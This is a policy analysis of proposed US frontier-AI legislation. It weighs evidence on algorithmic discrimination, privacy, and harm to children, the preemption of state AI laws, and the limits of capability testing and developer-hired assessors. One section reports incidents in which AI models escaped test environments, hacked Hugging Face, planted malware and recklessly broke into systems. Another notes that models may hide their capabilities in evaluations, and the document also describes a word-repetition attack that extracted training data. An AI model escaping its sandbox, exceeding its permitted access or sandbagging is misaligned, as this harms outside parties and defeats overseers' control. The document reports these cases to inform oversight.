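The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group that signed the Leadership Conference's July letter, has tested whether language models steer homebuyers toward or away from areas because of their race, a practice the Fair Housing Act prohibits. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as real estate agents in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York and to recommend five zip codes. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or gave no race. Some also gave preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools. The full test produced 20,160 data points.

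The researchers then calculated how closely a model's recommendations to a racial group followed that group's share of each zip code's population. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more Black residents a zip code had, the more often the model recommended it to Black buyers. In Los Angeles, with no preferences stated, the correlation for Black buyers was 0.90 for Mistral Large, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which had low incomes and high unemployment. They mostly sent other families with the same requests to the North Side.

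In Houston, by contrast, two models steered Black buyers away from areas with more Black residents once the prompts included preferences. Across the four cities, the study's tables list 63 statistically significant same-race correlations out of a possible 252. Chance alone would produce about 13. Fifty of the 63 ran toward the buyer's own group and the other 13 ran away from it. The models did steer buyers, but most combinations of model, city, race and prompt showed no detectable steering.

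Common Cause and eight other organizations (2026), including the alliance and the Leadership Conference, cited the study in a September letter to Senate leaders and wrote that leading models were "steering Black homebuyers to areas of lower economic opportunity". The claim fits the results for the Chicago families but is too broad for the results as a whole. The models tested are also old, and the prompts stated the buyer's race, which real customers may never do.

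### What researchers have found since 2019 in health care and lending

Studies of medical language models disagree, partly because they test different things. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed only the patient's social characteristics. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for others, and advanced scans more often for rich patients. Medical guidelines did not justify the differences. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, also found that racial and gender bias was common, though some of its evidence comes from models as old as GPT-3.5.

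Young and Matthews tested whether AI models judge pain differently depending on a patient's race and sex, and found almost no difference. They chose pain because American doctors treat it less in Black and Hispanic patients than in white patients. Their larger experiment ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point out of ten. The results are less reassuring for prescriptions, because a smaller experiment with four models couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

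Both results can be right. Young and Matthews describe another audit, of emergency triage, in which models changed a patient's priority in harmful ways in response to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but not race, language or insurance. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race while leaving other prejudices in place. An audit limited to race and sex, the categories with the strongest legal protection, would miss those other prejudices.

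*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records of about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender. These records are more valuable than a simulation because they show how much each loan earned. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, which suggests that those borrowers got relatively good prices. The lender's model had overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair-lending law. The study covers only loans that the company made, so it provides little evidence about people whom the company refused.

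Tests of language models in similar roles also find small or reversed gaps. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in mortgage approvals between applicants with typically Black and typically white names. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended doctors with female, Black, Hispanic or South Asian names one to three percentage points more often than doctors with white male names. The models never mentioned this preference when explaining their recommendations, so a customer could not have discovered it by asking.

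### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

The deployer's choices may matter more than the model. In the pain study, the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its configuration. A hospital could therefore buy a model that treats every race alike and still get dangerous prescriptions.

An employer's cutoff can have a similar effect. Suppose a model scores 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Sixty white and 54 Black applicants score above 50, but only ten white and five Black applicants score above 90. An employer that interviews everyone above 50 has an impact ratio of 0.9, while one that uses the same model on the same applicants but interviews only those above 90 has a ratio of 0.5. The developer couldn't calculate either ratio without knowing the cutoff.

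The results of a capability evaluation also depend on the setting, because a model can do more with extra tools. But testers can at least look for the worst result, while an auditor looking for discrimination has to know what usually happens.

### Privacy

The Leadership Conference supports its request for privacy rules with a Pew survey in which 81% of respondents feared that companies would use their information in ways they disliked. The survey measures worry, while evidence of actual exposure comes from studies of the models and the companies' own policies.

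Language models can leak personal data because they memorize some of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output passages from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI has since blocked this method, so the study shows that leakage can happen but not how often it happens now.

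Some leaks come from a product's interface rather than its model, so no test of the model would find them. In 2025, search engines displayed thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked a box making a shared link discoverable. Some of those users apparently did not understand what that meant. OpenAI removed the option.

Models can also infer what people never disclosed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as location, sex and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Because models can infer such traits, deleting sensitive fields is less likely to prevent discrimination. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open-weight models could detect demographic identity from anonymized résumés. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college,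 and the plaintiffs argue that this could have signaled his race.

Language models can give people different answers depending on who they appear to be. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits, although the eligibility rules did not depend on gender. But for the same symptoms, the models were more likely to advise non-white people than white people to see a doctor.

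Reuse of conversations is the best-established of these practices because the companies disclose it. King, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of six large American developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to target advertising. Whether this counts as harm depends on what users understood and whether they could realistically refuse. Either way, a capability evaluation cannot detect it, because it is a company policy.

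### Consumer harm and children

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press, the states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The states' allegations remain unproven, and they partly concern what the company told its customers, which capability evaluations don't examine.

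Missing records make such cases hard to judge from outside. Bot Mutiny describes a suit against Google over a 13-year-old's use of its Gemini chatbot. The suit relies on logs from her school laptop, which contain her searches but include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. The complaint accuses Google of suppressing the rest. Consumer cases can be more ordinary. In one, customers are suing xAI over automatic renewals. A federal judge refused to force them into arbitration, finding that the notice of xAI's terms was not reasonably conspicuous. The judge has not ruled on the charges themselves.

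For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful online content, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The Center judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. The researchers chose prompts to find failures, so 53% is not the rate an ordinary teenager would see. OpenAI has since replaced the models tested.

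Some young people also say that chatbots help them. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. Advice that users find helpful may still be unsafe, but a fair account of the harm has to include people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

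In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how often the chatbot helped them or made things worse. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a test using single questions could miss the most dangerous cases. Even a death that a chatbot was proven to have contributed to would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold.

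### What catastrophic-risk testing has already observed

Civil-rights groups and frontier testers both study real harms. In a September letter, Common Cause and its co-signers opposed a provision in a digital-asset bill that would let financial firms test AI while exempt from some consumer and civil-rights laws. They cited both discrimination and several incidents in which models had escaped from test environments.

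The letter's signers wrote that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of it a week later, after Hugging Face had gone to the police. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model escaped and put malware into a piece of open-source software. The signers concluded that models can already break rules, deceive people and cause harm outside a test. The incidents in the letter support the claims about rule-breaking and outside harm better than the claim about deception. Anthropic reviewed four other break-ins by its models and found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

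The cyber tests have also become harder to dismiss. On 1 December the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the network had no active defenders, the developers' safeguards were off and a setup error gave the models extra access. But the testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one.

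None of the escapes described in the letter caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the catastrophes in the bills remain forecasts, though they are now based partly on break-ins at real companies. Investigators could trace those break-ins to particular models, but the plaintiffs suing Workday still cannot do the same for most of their rejections.

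## The objection to trading state protections for federal testing

A federal AI law that leaves out discrimination does little harm to a rejected job applicant as long as her state can regulate hiring software itself. If the law also preempts state regulation, she loses a protection she already has or might have gained the next year, and gets only federal testing for weapons risks in return. This is why groups that might have ignored a bill about biological weapons organized against the Great American AI Act within days of its publication.

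### Earlier attempts at preemption

The groups had already opposed attempts to block state AI laws. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill. It covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it would have blocked most state laws on hiring software. Supporters offered to cut it to five years, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Congress left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill after state legislators and attorneys general objected. The AI provisions that did pass concerned how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

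On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A president can't void a state law by executive order, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking for a single national standard.

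When news reports in May suggested that Trahan was close to a deal with Obernolte, more than 40 organizations, including Tech Oversight (2026), wrote to ask her to reject any agreement that preempted state AI laws. The signers also included Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. They wrote before the sponsors had published a text. The June draft would not preempt one of the laws they cited, a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography, because that law punishes people who share the images and the draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

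### What the three-year bar covered

Under the June draft, no state could adopt or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's definition of development, which Bullock sets out, covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted laws on the use of AI after release and laws that apply to everyone, such as civil-rights statutes. It also preserved common-law remedies, such as product liability claims. The ban would have ended three years after enactment.

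The draft would have displaced few existing laws, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The FAQ lists three frontier-safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, that the draft would "federalize". It also lists a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. None of these laws is about discrimination. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

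Bullock expects courts to go further. He thinks the bar would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias statute, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. But courts have interpreted comparable phrases by considering a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses and federal law did not let states add their own rules for them.

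### The letter of 18 June

The fullest case against the bar is Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, the letter that more than 130 groups signed, among them AI Now, Data & Society, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. The Leadership Conference is not on the list of signers, though it rejected preemption in its own letter a month later. The argument runs as follows:

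1. A developer controls what a model does mainly by training it. Companies treat the filters they add afterwards as a "thin last line of defense".
2. If a state forbids a model to do something, such as refuse loans because of race, the developer has to change how it trains the model.
3. The developer can then argue that the state is regulating development and that federal law bars the rule, even if the rule never mentions training.
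4. A state attorney general with a small budget would face years of litigation over that argument, and might not bring the case at all.

If the signers are right about the attorneys general, companies would benefit from the bar even if courts always rejected their interpretation of it.

The groups can already point to companies' allies making this argument about California's AB 1064, which would have blocked the operation of AI systems that pose certain risks to children. Critics of the bill complained that companies would have to change how they train and evaluate their models to comply.

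The claim about training is too strong. A developer can also block an answer with a separate filter, remove information before the model sees it, or withdraw a feature. Anthropic has used separate classifiers since 2025 to block help with biological weapons. But filters work better for weapons than for discrimination, because a filter can recognize instructions for making a toxin, while nobody can tell that a score is biased by looking at one applicant. The loan example is weaker than it looks because fair-lending laws apply whether or not the lender uses AI, and the draft exempted such laws.

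The signers also wrote, incorrectly, that the June draft's bar on state regulation was no narrower than the earlier ones. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from regulating employers' use of hiring software, which the June draft would not do.

The signers did not object to testing for catastrophic risk. They wanted Congress to consider some of the draft's audit provisions in a bill without preemption, including enforcement by state attorneys general and CAISI's power to write rules for audits, but they complained that even these would not force a company to make its product safe. They also listed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the dangers of AI, citing the capability evaluations in the companies' own safety frameworks as evidence. Roll Call reported that one signer, the Alliance for Secure AI, had praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of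 control while opposing preemption.

### Two hiring laws under the June draft

Suppose a state requires employers that screen applicants with software to have an outside auditor calculate its impact ratio every year, and to stop using the software if the ratio drops below 0.8. The duty applies to the employer after the developer has released the model, and the employer can comply without anyone retraining the model, by lowering its cutoff, changing vendors or going back to human screeners. The June draft would leave this law in force even on Bullock's broad interpretation. He expects the draft to override a deployment law only if the law works mainly as a rule on development, or if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

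The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state AI laws put duties on both developers and deployers, and may require documentation or risk assessments before the release of systems that employers will use. A court might strike down the developer's duties and keep the employer's. Employers would then have to audit software whose developer had no duty to give them information about it.

Suppose the state requires developers to train the hiring models they sell not to lower an applicant's score for having a distinctively Black name. That law regulates training directly, and the June draft would have barred it. The state could instead forbid anyone to offer a hiring product that lowers scores for such names. This version regulates what companies sell, and a vendor might comply by deleting names before the model reads the résumés. But a model can often infer race from other details. If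 a court concluded that only retraining would remove the bias, it would probably treat the law as a rule on development, just as the Supreme Court treated the meat ban as a rule on slaughterhouses. The case would depend on expert evidence about how the model works, and the signers predicted this kind of slow, expensive dispute.

### Whether the threat of litigation deters states

A preemption defense could plausibly deter a state from suing even if the defense would probably fail. Suppose an attorney general has a case that would cost $1 million and has an 80% chance of winning $3 million for the state's residents. The expected recovery is $2.4 million, so the case is worth bringing. The company then raises a preemption defense. The state has a 90% chance of defeating it, but would have to spend another $2 million to do so. The expected recovery falls only to $2.16 million, but the total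 cost rises to $3 million. A state that considered only the money would drop the case, even though it would probably win. Attorneys general also sue to set precedents and to get re-elected, so some would go ahead anyway.

Colorado provides some evidence that federal pressure deters states from regulating AI. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favors free enterprise, reports that the Justice Department intervened against the state's AI law, Colorado paused enforcement, and a narrower replacement advanced (WLF, 2026). But Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law once, so the federal intervention was probably not the only cause.

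Elsewhere, the threats have not stopped Republicans and Democrats in state legislatures, who kept regulating AI within months of Trump's warning, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. The nine attorneys general who have sued OpenAI since June were evidently not deterred by its lawyers either, though they did not face a federal preemption statute. The letter's prediction is more credible for enforcement than for legislation, and most credible for small states.

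### The replies from the sponsors and the industry

Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that states would keep the powers the groups care about most, with full authority over the use of AI in housing, hiring, health care and credit. She would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and said that preemption without a meaningful standard is just a moratorium. She admitted that it is "genuinely difficult" to draw a clean line in law between models and the products built on them, and asked critics to show her where the wording failed. The three-year limit would force Congress to correct its mistakes by December 2029.

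This is a good answer for the law on employers' audits but a poor one for the law on training, since a state that wanted a training rule in 2027 would have to wait almost three years, while developers released several generations of models. It also didn't persuade many of the state legislators whose powers she was describing. On 16 June, 203 of them (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

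The sponsors also argue for uniformity. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," they wrote in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes. In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters later praised the FRONTIER Act for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork". The argument is stronger for rules on training AI than for rules on using it. A developer can't easily train fifty versions of a model, whereas large employers already follow different employment laws in each state. But the June draft offered uniform rules only on catastrophic risk. It would have displaced any state rules on training against bias without providing federal ones.

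In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also predates the June draft by seven months and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a bar limited to model development.

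CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The signers of the June letter wrote that states have passed very few laws that regulate AI and have deliberately kept those consistent. Both can be right, because a count of AI laws doesn't show how many place conflicting duties on the same company. The signers have a good case on frontier safety, where Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. However, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two states give them 72 hours.

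### What the later bills would do to state law

The sponsors considerably narrowed the bar on state laws in July. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting. A duty to train a hiring model against racial bias falls outside these areas, so the state law that the June draft would have barred would probably survive.

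A company might still challenge a state law on training under a proviso in Section 9. The section expressly protects state civil-rights and consumer laws on the use of AI, but only if they put no obligations on developers concerning training or release. A law on training would therefore lose that express protection, but to win, the company would have to show that the law falls within one of the three areas.

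The July text still has gaps that matter to consumer groups. Its bar on state incident-reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. The act exempts state laws that protect minors, but if a state required chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users, a developer could argue that federal law forbade it, even though the act's own reporting duty would not normally cover those deaths. The word "new" is also unclear, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at three existing state laws. Unlike the June bar, this one has no expiry date.

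Trahan went further on 19 November, announcing that a revised FRONTIER Act would use "floor preemption", which leaves stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act would do the same. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. It may last, since Democrats will control the House from January, and Axios expected in June that a Democratic majority would concede less to the industry on preemption.

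The Senate negotiators' September draft, by contrast, would have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some of them. After safety advocates criticized the bill, the company called the override wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

A federal floor can also cause disputes, because a state law may be stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the July FRONTIER Act. If California's law also covered an incident that the federal act left out, a court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

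Even so, most of the June letter's argument no longer applies where stronger state laws survive. A state could regulate training as well as deployment, so its attorney general would not have to spend years litigating which of the two a rule concerns. The signers had asked for a strong federal floor that states could build on, and the December bills come close to that in their treatment of state law. Companies would keep their other defenses, such as claims that a state law restricts speech or burdens interstate commerce, and the Justice Department's task force can keep challenging state laws.

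Even if states kept their protections, federal testing would still not cover biased software. In their op-ed, the sponsors of the June draft objected to protections that depend on a person's zip code, but leaving biased software to the states makes protection against it depend on where a person lives.

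## Who does the testing and what their results can show

A law's tests have to be good enough to reveal the harms it covers. Data & Society and the AI Now Institute both doubt, for different reasons, that capability evaluations show whether an AI system is safe. Data & Society thinks evaluators focus too narrowly on the model and give the people it affects too small a role in the evaluation. AI Now thinks AI developers have dropped the standards that engineers apply to aircraft and nuclear plants.

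### Testing a system together with the people around it

Data & Society favors sociotechnical evaluation, which means testing a system together with its users, the institution that runs it and the people it affects. An evaluator of a hiring model would watch recruiters at work to see whether they ever overrule a low score and whether rejected applicants can get the decision reviewed. In a brief on AI governance, Data & Society (2024) points out that safety engineers have long worked this way and cites an analysis by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of deaths in public tests of self-driving cars.

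In one such test, in March 2018, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. A test of the software could have caught that flaw, but not the other problems. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. It also rarely checked whether operators were watching the road, and the operator that night was looking at her phone.

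AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) describes it as a way to find and fix the places where a system doesn't work as intended. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events. The researchers found that most exercises consist of typing prompts into a finished model. They consider this useful but much narrower than military or cybersecurity red-teaming, which also looks for weaknesses in an organization's routines. For example, such a red team would check whether a lab's safety staff can actually delay a launch.

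The FRONTIER Act partly meets this criticism. Its IVOs, the licensed private assessors, would have to examine a company's governance and risk monitoring as well as its models, but only for catastrophic risk. Red-teaming can be broader. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, included discriminatory outputs among the flaws that red teams should look for.

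The bill does much less about participation. Singh and colleagues object that public events let people criticize a model only after a company has built it, and they want the public involved while the design can still change. Academics and civil-society leaders raised participation with the federal AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, and asked it to cover a wider range of harms, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). Under the July bill, members of the public could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to review developers' reports but not the public's.

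Participation would improve the results more for some harms than for others. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, recommend that people with direct experience of a problem help to design evaluations, collect the data and interpret them. Rejected applicants could tell an auditor about a confusing form or an unexplained lack of response that isn't in any log. They are unlikely to know whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, but they have as much right as anyone to a say in how much epidemic risk is acceptable. AI Now's argument starts from that right.

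### How safety engineers judge a system

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, and Sarah Myers West argue that an engineer can call a system safe only for a particular use, in a particular setting, and against a limit on risk that society has already set. They wrote about military uses of AI more than a year before the FRONTIER Act, but much of their reasoning applies to the Act.

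They take the idea of a limit from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr suggested that nuclear power should kill at most about one person in 10,000 each year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and that designers should aim far lower. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept.

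Engineers then work backwards from the limit. If pressure in a chemical plant surges to a dangerous level about once every ten years, and the public will accept one explosion in 10,000 years, the relief valve may fail in no more than one surge in 1,000. The valve must therefore meet safety integrity level 3, on a scale from level 1 (failure 1% to 10% of the time) to level 4 (0.001% to 0.01%). The plant's owner must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant meets the limit under its actual operating conditions.

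A capability score alone does not show how dangerous a model is. If a model correctly answers 60% of expert questions about virus experiments, the score does not show how many people would try to misuse it, how many of them could do the laboratory work, or how often the developer's safeguards would stop them. A model that scores 40% could be more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Khlaaf and West compare general AI tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation regulators approve a specific design against requirements for its type.

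They also accuse developers of using engineers' terms without the methods behind them. Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target. Other developers and researchers proposed to show that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but did not define the term or give it a probability.

This is a strong argument against treating a general test score as proof that a model is fit to choose military targets or prescribe drugs. It is weaker against testing for weapons risks, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't specify how strangers will use it. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is an old problem, citing nuclear proliferation. But governments base proliferation controls partly on capability. International inspectors apply stricter rules to uranium enriched to 20% or more,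 whatever its stated purpose. A capability evaluation could likewise trigger precautions even if it doesn't measure the whole risk. Khlaaf and West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when evaluators combine them with systematic safety analysis.

Some of their paper is out of date. They called the dangerous capabilities speculative and wrote that models cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, points out that in the past year models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The complaint about missing thresholds still holds, because evaluators still cannot quantify the resulting deaths or losses per year.

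The FRONTIER Act does set a limit of sorts by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress would set that principle, as Starr wanted, but companies would make the first calculation for their own products. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* because developers have a strong incentive to release a risky model. An IVO would review the company's judgment, but the bill gives neither of them a number to apply.

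### When a test finds nothing

A capability evaluation is better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or given it too little time, or the model may have hidden what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, acknowledges that finding no evidence of something in an evaluation is not strict evidence that it is absent.

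Testing can miss rare failures even if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If testers ask for dangerous help 300 times and never get it, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar requests would succeed about 10,000 times. This estimate also assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, who can study the model for months. So while a bad result can be reason enough to delay a release, a good result doesn't justify much confidence without other evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) similarly concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe for people in real-world conditions.

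Supporters of early testing can fairly argue that a test before release can find a hazard before anyone is exposed to it. Nobody should wait for a real epidemic to learn that a model helps people start one. Evidence from use is better suited to frequent, individually smaller harms, such as biased rejections. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for evaluators to collect that kind of evidence routinely, because laboratory tests reveal little about AI's wider effects on society.

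Congress could require both. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft and supports the July bill, wants binding rules for evaluating models during development, before release and once they are widely used, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Lori Trahan's office.

### The developer hires its own assessor

The results are also only as trustworthy as the testers. Khlaaf said in her *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that independent evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was talking about the British government's testing body, but the FRONTIER Act would create a closer commercial relationship between testers and developers, because each very large developer would choose and hire its own IVO.

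The U.S. House of Representatives text has several protections against a compliant assessor:

- The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules, and IVOs would have to report where their money comes from.
- An IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a license, and could lose the license if that changed.
- It could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.
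- The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check the findings.

The bill is stricter about large developers' annual auditors than about IVOs. It forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's results. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, although the Commerce Department could add both. The section also does not prevent a developer from replacing an IVO whose reports it dislikes.

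The threat of replacement would be serious in such a small market. If three IVOs shared the roughly five developers in the top tier, an IVO that lost one client would lose half or all of its required assessment work. Competition could then reward leniency. Fear of losing its license would encourage an IVO to be strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its license for years before anyone discovered a mistake.

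An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But Congress could copy the whole arrangement by having the Commerce Department assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on developers.

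AI Now, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference do not appear to have published objections to the bill's terms on IVO payment, redaction or immunity, so the case against those terms is an inference from the text and from experience with other auditors. The groups' published criticisms are broader. The Consumer Federation of America said in June that the earlier draft would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state". In a coalition letter that Demand Progress posted that month, the signatories opposed the draft as a whole but accepted that its transparency requirements for the largest developers were worthwhile.

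The June draft would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper noted, but ARI says the July bill gives them no way to report violations. An employee could use the public's channel to report a safety incident, but not to report that the company had misled its IVO. This gap is significant because assessors depend on the company for most of their information.

### Redacted reports and immunity from lawsuits

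Within 30 days of receiving an IVO's report, a developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could redact trade secrets, personal information, details about cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and anything that might endanger public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the full report, and either of them, or a participating state attorney general, could ask for a review of an excessive redaction.

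Journalists, researchers and members of the public could not ask for that review. They also could not use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, because the bill exempts the reports and their supporting materials. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is a particular concern because a company could use it to hide the weaknesses of its safeguards, which outside experts would most want to examine.

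Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of the prompts that got a model to help with a nerve agent would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also warned that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But neither concern requires a company to hide how many tests the IVO ran, how long it had, what access the company refused, or whether it considered the safeguards adequate. The bill already requires IVOs to report limits on their access, and Congress could bar companies from redacting those limits or the IVO's final verdict.

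IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents before the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

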